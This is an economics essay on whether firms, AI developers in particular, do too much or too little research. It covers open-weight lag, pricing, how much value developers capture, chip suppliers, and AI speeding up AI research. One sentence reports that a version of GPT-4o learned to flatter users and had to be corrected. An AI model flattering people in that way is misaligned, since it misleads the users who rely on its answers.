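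The usual method thus leaves the $60 out of the social return and overstates the private return, because it credits the innovator with the full price of the output that its competitors lose. Okumura also finds that competitors' lost profit is a poor guide to the social cost. In his model of US public companies in 2015, lost output accounts for 76% of the fall in competitors' profits after a typical innovation, whereas Bloom and his co-authors assumed half.

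Using the knowledge spillovers from the 2013 study, Okumura calculates that the social return is 6.24 times the private return. Applying the 2013 study's method to the same model economy gives a ratio of 2.62, close to the study's own result (a 55% social return divided by a 21% private return). That method credits the innovator with the output competitors lose. Without that credit, the ratio is 5.01, so removing it explains most of the gap between 2.62 and 6.24.

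On this account, the original study understated how far companies under-invest. But the 6.24 relies on the original study's estimate of spillovers, so it is not independent evidence that they are large. Without spillovers, the ratio is only 1.14. With spillovers, other assumptions about competition and market size give ratios from 5.4 to 6.9.

The calculation also covers only small improvements in how firms make their existing products. A firm that wins a whole market gains much more than a saving on its current output, so the argument about the next worker doesn't apply to a winner-take-all race.

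### Should small innovators get more help?

Many countries give small firms larger tax credits for research. Given Okumura's results, the case for these larger credits depends on spillovers, because small firms that expand often draw workers away from competitors with higher markups, as in the example.

A dollar of research spending costs society about $1.20, because the workers and equipment would otherwise have produced goods that sell for 20% more than they cost to make. Firms with less than 5% of their market do 40% of the research in Okumura's data. Without spillovers, 97% of that research would bring society less than it costs, or 91% if firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities. With the spillovers from the 2013 study, the benefit exceeds the cost for 99.7% of the research done by the firms, large and small, that generate spillovers.

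Small firms, however, seem to generate fewer spillovers. Bloom and colleagues found that they tend to work in technological niches, where few others can use what they learn. In the 2010 draft, average technological closeness to other firms was 0.029 for the smallest quarter of firms and 0.054 for the largest quarter. On spillovers alone, larger firms would deserve the bigger subsidy. But small firms may have more trouble borrowing for research, which is a separate reason to help them. The sample also included few small firms, all of them publicly traded.

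### How much more research would be best?

A high social return implies that more research would be worthwhile, but not how much more, because the return falls as research increases. Jones and Williams (1997) addressed this problem in a working paper, published in a journal the following year. Earlier studies had estimated returns from 30% to more than 100%. New theories of growth, such as Aghion and Howitt's, had cast doubt on what these estimates meant, because in those theories there can be too much research as well as too little.

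Jones and Williams concluded that, in such theories, the earlier estimates are a lower bound on the true social return to research. Using a cautious estimate of a 30% social return, they found that the best amount of research was at least four times the actual amount.

Lucking and colleagues connect this work to a simplified long-run formula in which the social return to research equals a constant times the growth rate of knowledge, divided by the share of output spent on research. The long-run growth rate doesn't depend on that share, so doubling the share halves the return. If the social return is 30% and money can earn 7.5% elsewhere, the share should quadruple, because that would bring the return down to 7.5%.

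The formula leaves out duplicated effort. If doubling the number of researchers produced only 40% more new ideas, an extra researcher would be worth less than the average one. Lucking and his co-authors left this effect out because economists disagree about its size. Jones and Williams included it in a broader model in their 2000 paper, *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, and still usually found that there is too little research.

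Bloom and colleagues noted that their results were similar to those of Jones and Williams, who found social returns two to four times as high as private ones. The agreement is encouraging because one approach starts from individual companies and the other from the growth of the whole economy. Yet the 2010 draft put the best amount of research at only two to three times the actual amount. Economists agree much more on the direction of the gap than on its size. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) still finds little consensus on how large the benefits are or how to measure spillovers.

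### What an average can tell us about one race

These results suggest that an industry we know nothing else about is more likely to do too little research than too much. They are much weaker evidence about a single race between a few firms, because the average return can be high even if some research is worth nothing to society. If 95% of research spending brought society a return of 60% and the other 5%, spent on close races, brought nothing, the average would still be 57%.

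Firms in such a race are also the hardest to study with this method. It relies on pairs of firms that are close in technology but not in products, or close in products but not in technology, and racing firms are usually close in both. When Bloom and colleagues model a patent race in their supplement, they drop the distinction between the two kinds of closeness, because it makes no sense when only the winner profits.

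They checked how much their results depend on firms that are close in both ways by treating every pair that scored above 0.1 on both measures as unrelated. The effect of others' knowledge on productivity fell from 0.19 to 0.11, and the effect of competitors' research on market value went from −0.083 to −0.060. With these estimates, the simple formulas would still give a social return about twice the private return. This supports the finding for industry in general, but the check ignores the links between the firms most likely to be racing each other.

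The estimates are also harder to apply when the prize is very large, because they come from modest differences in ordinary research budgets and assume that a 1% increase in a budget has the same percentage effect whatever its size. In the three-firm race analysed earlier, making the prize ten times larger reduced the capture share at which over-investment begins from 22% to 2.8%. The estimates would not reflect a change like that. Measured output also excludes harm to people outside the industry, which could be large if firms rush a dangerous technology.

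The studies contain some direct evidence of rivalry, since firms spend more on research when their competitors do. According to Lucking and colleagues, this response has become stronger. In the late 1980s, a 10% increase in competitors' research was associated with an increase of about 0.2% in a firm's own research relative to its sales, which was too small to distinguish from zero. By 2010–2015, the increase was about 0.8%. Firms in a race might respond this way, but firms that match their competitors' spending can still all be spending too little.

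## How quickly do others catch up with a leading AI model, and who gets the benefit?

Whether AI developers do too much or too little research depends partly on their capture share and runner-up payoff. Both depend on how soon other companies can sell a model as good as the leader's.

Much of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading companies keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through those companies or their partners. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, anyone with enough computing power can run a model with the same abilities.

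### How many months behind?

For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between its release and the first day a closed model on public sale had scored as high on an index of tests. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it for download on 4 November 2026. Paying customers had been using it since 23 October, so for them the lag was 52 days. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the open-weight lag had grown to 93 days.

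How long others take to catch up depends heavily on which tests are used. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched OpenAI's GPT-4o only 71 days after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four other tests and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

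Government testers have found wider gaps than developers' figures suggest. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's published results put the model about two months behind the leaders, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. DeepSeek's model solved 74% of a well-known public set of software problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

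Private tests are harder to prepare for than public ones, because public questions can end up in a model's training data and developers can tune their models towards them. Some public tests have also become too easy to separate good models from better ones. On three mathematics contests, both models scored at least 96%.

Cybersecurity tests ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry tested a newer model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found a gap near the top of the four-to-seven-month range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both the cybersecurity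 and general abilities of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General | 2 at release, 3 in December |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | General | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
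| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

The longer AISI figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the shorter one comes from separate, smaller tasks. Kimi K3 also did worse on the long attack than its 95-day lag on Raschka's index suggests. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. A model can therefore be close to the leaders on exam questions but well behind on long practical jobs, which businesses probably pay more for.

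The leading closed developers are closer to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model were tied for first on Epoch AI's index, and that Google was the closest it had been to the lead since February. Three weeks later, Anthropic set a new record.

The OECD defines the frontier as the best performance available at each price, and a model stays on it for only a few months. Products become outdated faster than their developers lose customers, because a model can leave the frontier when the same company releases a better one.

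### How the followers do it

Some developers publish their methods, especially those that release open-weight models. Researchers also change jobs and take their knowledge of what failed with them. Suppose ten methods look equally promising, each costs $100 million to test, and only one works. A laboratory testing them in turn will spend $550 million on average to find it, but one that hires somebody who already knows which method works will spend $100 million.

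Just knowing that something can be done also helps others catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't explain how to build one. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published its method. Other companies soon used the same approach.

Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary from October, 佘 (2026) writes that the accusations grew when Chinese developers released no flagship models for two months after American companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which clearly improved on an earlier model. The company had attributed that earlier model's gains to its own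 design work. 佘 treats the release as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

It is evidence against that extreme claim, but we can't tell from it how much distillation contributes. Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or found ways around them. Distillation can shorten a follower's lag but can't put the follower ahead, because nobody can train on a model's answers before that model is available.

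A company still needs skilled researchers and a great deal of computing power to use what it learns through any of these channels.

### What takes longer to copy

Computing capacity spreads much more slowly than ideas. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A very large data centre takes a year or two to build. If a newcomer invents a much better method, established developers may copy it and apply it on a larger scale before the newcomer's own data centre is ready.

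A shortage of chips also limits what a follower can earn from a good model. Every answer uses computing power, so a company with few chips can't serve many customers even if its model is as good as the leader's.

Rivals can't buy access to an unreleased model or train on its answers. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score with private models before they sold anything. If a leader used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that matched it three months after the release would be six months behind. But an unreleased model earns nothing from customers, so it benefits its owner only when the owner uses it in its own work.

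Feedback from customers may also be hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training models directly on users' reactions. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately sends no such feedback to its developer.

### What competition does to prices

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history.

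Imitators account for only part of the fall in AI prices. AISI compared the cost of cybersecurity tasks that two models both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at list prices, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. But Opus 4.5 was an expensive flagship from five months earlier. CAISI compared the same DeepSeek model with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. The DeepSeek model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Most of the price drop had therefore already come with OpenAI's own small model.

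A lower price doesn't necessarily reduce the developer's share of the value either. If the cost of running a model falls from $5 to $1 and the price from $10 to $2, the developer still keeps half of its revenue. Customers may also buy much more. Developers charge by the token, which is a piece of text, and the OECD notes that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than a chatbot does. The total cost of using AI can therefore rise while the price per token falls.

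A customer's next-best option limits what a developer can charge. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a customer if the best closed model does it, and $90 if an open-weight model does it, because someone has to correct more mistakes. The closed model costs $7 to run and the open one $5. If competition pushes the price of the open model down to its running cost, the customer gains $85 by using it. The closed developer can then charge at most $15, for a profit of $8. This profit equals what the closed model adds for society, because it raises the total gain from $85 to $93.

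Now suppose the second-best model is closed too, and its owner charges $12 instead of $5. The customer would gain $78 from using it, so the leader can charge $22 and make $15 in profit. The leader still adds only $8 for society, and the other $7 is profit that the rival has lost. Business stealing between AI developers therefore depends on the runner-up's profit margin, which cheap open-weight models reduce.

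If no other model can do the job at all, the leader can charge almost $100. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and the cost of a task drops steeply once an open model can do it.

In *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), Garicano and Saa-Requejo argued that competition will pass most of the value to users. A business can switch AI providers by changing a setting in its software, whereas someone who leaves Facebook loses contact with friends there. If the leading developers raised their prices together, many customers could move to cheaper open models. At the time, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

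Many customers pay 22 times as much for Opus despite having a cheaper alternative, so they evidently don't think the two models are interchangeable. Developers of better open-weight models also charge more. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives that model's price as $10 per million tokens of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. So open-weight models do hold prices down, but the limit they set is much higher than $1.15 for customers who need nearly the best model.

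### How much do users gain?

Consumer surplus doesn't appear in any company's accounts, so economists have to ask people what a product is worth to them. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They offered Americans a choice between keeping tools such as ChatGPT for the next month and giving them up for money. Users wanted about $98 on average to give them up. For some 82 million users over a year, that comes to about $97 billion in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

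People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so this method tends to produce high values. A few users who name very large sums can also raise the average considerably. The survey covers individuals in one country, so it leaves out most of what businesses and foreign users gain. It also doesn't count any harm that one person's use of AI does to others. The figure describes AI in 2024, when models could do much less than now.

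The gain to businesses is harder to survey because it depends on how they use the technology. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the value to go to organisations that redesign their work around AI. They imagine a tax authority that uses a model to find suspected fraud. The authority must still justify each decision legally and deal with appeals, so a slightly better model helps it little. A six-month-old model may be almost as good as the newest one for such a customer, which weakens the leader's ability to charge more.

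### A rough capture share

With $7 billion of revenue and $97 billion of consumer surplus, developers would have received about 7% of the total in 2024. But out of that revenue, developers pay for electricity and computing power every time somebody uses a model. If these costs took half of the revenue, $3.5 billion would be left, and the capture share would be about 3.5%.

Reported profits and losses aren't the right measure either, because companies subtract research spending when they calculate them. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from its existing models, after running costs, and spends $12 billion developing new ones. It reports a $2 billion loss, but the full $10 billion counts towards the capture share.

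Anthropic is an example of how different these figures can be. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that in May 2026 it told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion in the first quarter, and its first operating profit, of about $559 million. That profit is roughly five cents for every dollar of revenue. The company expected to return to losses later in the year, and it was unclear how it had counted revenue and costs.

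Developers can't easily stop this spending. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and a company that stops to collect its profits will soon have an outdated product. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare AI developers to EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its earnings from the scanner on staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

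Anthropic's expected revenue for that quarter was larger than the US revenue of all four companies in 2024. If users' surplus has grown more slowly than revenue, the capture share has risen. The next table shows the share under different assumptions about how much users gain per dollar spent and how much of that dollar the developer keeps after running costs.

| Users' surplus per dollar of revenue | Developer keeps 25 cents | Developer keeps 50 cents |
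|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 33% |
| $3 | 8% | 14% |
| $5 | 5% | 9% |
| $14, as in 2024 | 2% | 3% |

The middle two rows seem most reasonable for late 2026, and they give a capture share of about 5% to 14%. The 2024 ratio is probably too high now, because many more people and businesses pay for AI, and they pay more. The top row would mean that users gain only as much as they spend, which is hard to believe when so many use free versions. By comparison, innovators across the US economy would have to keep close to 10% before research costs if they paid for all the research themselves.

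This estimate is weak because it rests on one survey and on guesses about how things have changed since. It also omits what other researchers learn from the developers, which would lower the share, and harm to outsiders, which would raise it.

### What do the followers earn?

The runner-up payoff depends heavily on how far behind a company finishes and whether it gives its model away. A closed developer a few weeks behind can sell to the same customers as the leader. GPT-6.1 Sol's price is half that of Claude Opus 5.5, so OpenAI would take in half as much revenue from selling the same number of tokens. The runner-up payoff from ordinary sales could then be a substantial fraction of the prize.

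A company that releases its model for download earns much less from it, because anyone with suitable chips can run the same model and sell access, which keeps the original developer's price close to cost. Z.ai, one such company, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. That figure has doubled every year since 2022, and another doubling would bring it to $210 million in 2026. Anthropic expected revenue of about $15.7 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

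Investors nevertheless valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, about 620 times its 2025 revenue. Z.ai is still in the race, and its shareholders are paying partly for the chance that it will lead or find a profitable market of its own. In the race model, its market value is closer to Z, the value of still being in the race, than to U, which a company receives once it has lost. The $65 billion is therefore not a measure of what finishing behind is worth.

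### Profit for the chip suppliers

Users gain at the developers' expense, and so do the few companies that supply developers with computing power. The OECD reports that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that much of the value of AI therefore goes to Nvidia, to the three leading makers of memory chips, and to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the advanced processors.

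However, they also observe that these suppliers ration chips instead of raising prices until demand falls to match supply, so developers value chips at much more than they pay for them. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, sells for $40,000 and is worth $60,000 to the developer that gets it. The suppliers make $30,000 and the developer gains $20,000. Rationing therefore leaves part of the value with developers that have long-term contracts, and none with new competitors.

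Suppliers' profit is part of the outside benefit S, so counting it slightly lowers the developers' capture share. If users gain $3 and the developer keeps 50 cents for each dollar of revenue, counting 25 cents of supplier profit lowers the share from 14% to 13%.

High chip prices have a more important effect on how much research developers do. Suppose a project costs a developer $1 billion, of which $300 million is monopoly profit for its suppliers. That $300 million is a transfer, so the project uses up only $700 million of labour, materials and energy. If the resulting model is worth $900 million, society gains $200 million from the project. But no developer would pay for it, even one that could collect the whole $900 million.

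Suppliers' monopoly profits hold down investment in research, as does firms' inability to capture all of its social value. In the three-firm race for $100 million, firms over-invested if they captured more than 22% of the social value. If a third of what they spend is monopoly profit for suppliers, the planner's costs are a third lower than the firms' at every speed, and the threshold rises to 33%.

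High chip prices, however, discourage worthwhile research only to the extent that suppliers could make more chips for less than they charge and choose not to. While the factories are full, a chip that goes to one developer is unavailable to another customer. Society then loses the value of whatever that customer would have done with it, which may be as high as the price or higher. AI chips used 9% of the output of TSMC's N3 process, one of its most advanced, in 2025, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite projections of 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027.

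## How large is the prize for leading in AI, and could a lead last?

An AI developer usually leads for only a few months, but a lead can be worth a great deal if it has even a small chance of lasting. Suppose the leader earns $100 billion a year more than it would as a follower. If its chance of losing the lead is d per year and the interest rate is r, being ahead is worth

$100 billion / (r + d).

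At an interest rate of 10%, a lead that lasts three months on average (d = 4) is worth about $24 billion, and one that never ends (d = 0) is worth $1 trillion. A lead that has a 5% chance of being permanent and otherwise lasts three months on average is worth about $73 billion, two thirds of which comes from the 5% chance.

These amounts are the difference between the prize V and the runner-up payoff U. To estimate this difference for AI, we need to know how much more a leader can earn than a follower and what could make a lead last.

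### What companies' investment implies

Companies' spending gives a clue to the profits they expect, which nobody can observe directly. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to infer expected profits. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put the total for 2026 at $755 billion, based mostly on the companies' forecasts, and they estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

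They assume that the last dollar of investment just breaks even and that the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to productivity. AI equipment loses about 25% of its value each year, so investing $155 billion a year would maintain a stock of $620 billion. Suppose productivity then rises to g times its old level. The companies have to replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand the stock to 620g, and maintain the larger stock for three more years. In billions of dollars, that costs

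155 + 620(g − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620g.

Total investment from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which gives a g of about 2.7. The investment therefore makes sense only if AI has made this equipment about 2.7 times as productive.

The larger stock of equipment is worth about $1,670 billion. Under the same assumptions, if investors require a 15% return, the rate Wachter and Wachter use, the equipment has to earn 40% of its value each year to cover that return and the cost of replacement. Breaking even therefore takes about $670 billion a year after staff, electricity and other costs, compared with about $250 billion before the expansion. Companies that hope to do better than break even must expect to earn more than $670 billion a year between them.

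This payoff comes from AI in general rather than from leading. Wachter and Wachter base Amazon's 2027 figure partly on its agreements to supply computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Amazon can profit whichever of them is ahead. Much of the equipment will be used to serve customers rather than for research.

For the years after 2027, Wachter and Wachter consider two further jumps in productivity of the same size, each with a 50% chance.

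| Further jumps | Chance | AI sector's share of output | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the table shows a range of outcomes rather than a forecast. Some executives expect more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as equivalent to 300 million more workers each producing $175,000 a year, which would add $52 trillion to annual world output.

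### Acting on an exaggerated prize

Firms decide how fast to race based on how large they believe the prize is, even if they are wrong. In the earlier three-firm race for $100 million, each firm ran at a speed of 0.30. If the firms wrongly believed the prize was $1 billion, each would run at a speed of 2.92. Each would spend about $134 million on average before the race ended, for a one-in-three chance of winning the actual prize of $100 million.

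Each firm's belief can look reasonable by itself and still be inconsistent with the others. If five companies each build enough capacity to serve 40% of the market, together they will have twice as much as the market needs. Wachter and Wachter raise this possibility and add that the whole industry may be overoptimistic, as telecom companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. But they also list reasons why firms may invest too little. Cautious managers may not want to risk their companies, and a firm with monopoly power may hold back capacity to keep prices high.

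Public predictions are weak evidence of what executives believe, since a company that needs to raise money benefits from sounding optimistic. Spending is better evidence because the company loses money if it is wrong, although it may spend heavily only to avoid falling behind.

### A huge market can offer a small prize

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, about six times today's. In their scenario, four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year, but fierce competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as a grocery chain's, so each makes a profit of $100 billion a year. If all four earn the same amount whichever has the best model, the leader gets no extra profit from leading.

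Estimates of the revenue needed to justify AI investment also depend heavily on profit margins. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites J.P. Morgan's estimate that investors need $650 billion of revenue a year to earn 10% on $5 trillion of investment. That return is $500 billion a year, so more than three quarters of the revenue would have to be profit. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, assume a 5% margin, at which companies would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover an investment of $4–8 trillion within five years.

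Margins would be much higher if one company could drive out the rest. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, warn that the rising cost of training could make AI a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Suppose developers together earn $30 billion a year in profit before research costs. The market can support three developers if each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, but only one if each must spend $30 billion. If total profit also tripled, to $90 billion, the market could still support three. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or profits will grow faster.

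Goldstein and Salib expect several firms to survive. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. They add that training costs are small relative to revenue, and that customers may want more than one model because different models are better at different tasks.

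Falling costs make it cheap to match an old model, but building a leading one is still expensive. Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion with a training run costing perhaps $1 billion. A company at the frontier also has to pay researchers and run many experiments that fail, then do both again for the next model. Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore stronger against a monopoly over AI in general than against a small group of firms controlling the frontier.

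Large leads have not lasted so far. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, reached third place within 17 months of its founding. But AI did little of the research in those years, and leads may last longer once it does more.

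### AI that speeds up its developer's research

A developer with better private models than its rivals can use them to build its next model faster, and that model is an even better research tool. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and argue that it could let the leader pull steadily further ahead as long as progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

The loop could make a lead more valuable even if the lead stays the same length in months. If each developer's speed depends only on its own models, a rival three months behind gets every speed-up three months later and stays three months behind. But at ten times the old speed, those three months contain as much progress as two and a half years did before. Customers might then have no close substitute for the leader's model, and the leader could charge much more.

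The lead, measured in months, would grow if the leader also used its profits to buy chips that its rivals needed. It would shrink if followers could use the leader's models in their own research. According to Brookings, xAI used Anthropic's Claude this way through Cursor, a coding program, until Anthropic cut off its access in January 2026. Such restrictions make the loop more valuable to the leader, as does keeping its best models private.

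METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the best outside evidence of a speed-up. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusual access. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

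Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. That suggests its methods give it an advantage, but that rivals who learned about them could copy them.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found that AI had automated some parts of AI research, with humans still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. Yet the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term to mean AI systems helping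 scientists to design, train and debug their successors.

Both statements can be true. If research problems become 1.5 times as hard each year and AI makes researchers 1.5 times as productive, progress continues at the same pace, although it would have slowed without AI. The lab may also have changed between October and late November. But Kavukcuoglu described a cause and didn't report a measured speed-up, so the interview doesn't overturn the report's finding.

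Also in November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast isn't independent evidence of a speed-up.

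The evidence for faster research is stronger than the evidence for a lasting lead. If all the leading developers speed up together, none gains months on the others. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that one laboratory will improve its AI so quickly that competition ends. But developers don't need to think this likely for it to raise the value of being ahead. In the example at the start, a 5% chance of a permanent lead tripled that value.

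### Data from users

Users' questions and reactions to a popular product can also provide training data that makes the next model better and attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that AI developers benefit from this feedback loop, but note that user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that the loop can favour the follower if extra data soon becomes less useful. Suppose the leader has 100 million rated conversations and the follower has 25 million. If each collects another 25 million, the leader's data grows by 25% while the follower's doubles.

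Goldstein and Salib think user data is now almost irrelevant. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Progress then depends on engineers who can create good problems and virtual environments. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as in 2025, when OpenAI had to correct a version of GPT-4o that had learned to flatter people.

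Data from businesses could matter more. A company's records of processing thousands of insurance claims, for example, include mistakes and exceptions that are hard to invent in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapur report that businesses have so far been wary of letting developers train on such material. But a developer might need only one willing company in each industry, and could pay it to agree.

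### The cost of switching

Customers may stay with a developer after its model has fallen behind. Suppose a business would have to spend $60,000 on retraining and new software to move to an equally good rival. Over a three-year contract, its current supplier can charge $20,000 a year more than the rival without losing the customer. But competing developers can foresee this, so they may offer a discount of up to $60,000 to sign the customer in the first place. Switching costs therefore give developers a reason to hurry, but developers may give up some of the later profit in these early discounts.

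For now, customers can easily switch providers, and market shares have moved quickly. Brookings reports that by the end of 2025, Anthropic had 40% of business spending on AI models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI had led two years earlier.

Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to make it harder for customers to switch. An AI service can build up a memory of a customer's documents, projects and ways of working. Employees get used to one product and may forget how to do the task without it. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Tag, which works more like a colleague than a tool. If such a system held the unwritten knowledge of every team in a company, replacing it could be harder than replacing an employee.

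Large customers can resist lock-in by demanding a contractual right to move their data. Much of that data also sits in software from companies such as Salesforce and SAP, which have no reason to make it easy for AI developers to use. Common technical standards would help further by letting customers replace the model and keep its memory. Lock-in is a plausible source of lasting profit, but the shifts in market share show that it hasn't protected leaders so far.

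### Moving into applications

Like Garicano and Saa-Requejo, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to leave little profit in selling access to a model. They studied railways, electricity, airlines and three other older industries that needed large investments. The companies that built the infrastructure usually kept little of the value. Airlines typically make profits of 2–4% of revenue. Business software companies, by contrast, have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

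They therefore expect AI developers to sell finished products and services instead of raw access to their models. This is already happening in programming. Cursor built its coding program largely on Anthropic's models and was one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025, Anthropic launched a competing program, Claude Code. A year later, according to Brookings, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market.

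A developer in this position can favour its own product by limiting its competitors' access to the model. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing products. In 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to its models when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software. But a company that loses access to one model can switch to another of similar quality, or to a Chinese open-weight model. Brookings therefore doubts that refusing to supply competitors will work while so many alternatives exist.

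AI developers also have to compete with established software companies. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for, and their sales teams know the customers. If profits move from models to applications, the company with the best model may not collect them. Applications could make profits last longer without making the best model more valuable.

### New value and other people's income

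A developer that moves into applications or replaces workers can earn more in profit than it adds in value to society. If Claude Code wins a customer from Cursor with a product that is no better, Anthropic gains roughly the profit that Cursor loses. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal and financial information and software, fell after Anthropic released tools for those fields in February 2026. Brookings thought investors had probably overreacted, but the falls show that investors expected some of Anthropic's gain to come at others' expense.

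Workers' pay could be a much larger source of transfers than software profits. Narayanan and Kapur note that a company selling digital workers can compete for everything that employers spend on labour. Taking that spending from workers is business stealing from outside the group of racing firms, and it reduces the outside benefit S. Wachter and Wachter's figures can't separate such transfers from new value, because their model holds the output of the rest of the economy fixed and assumes that wages adjust smoothly.

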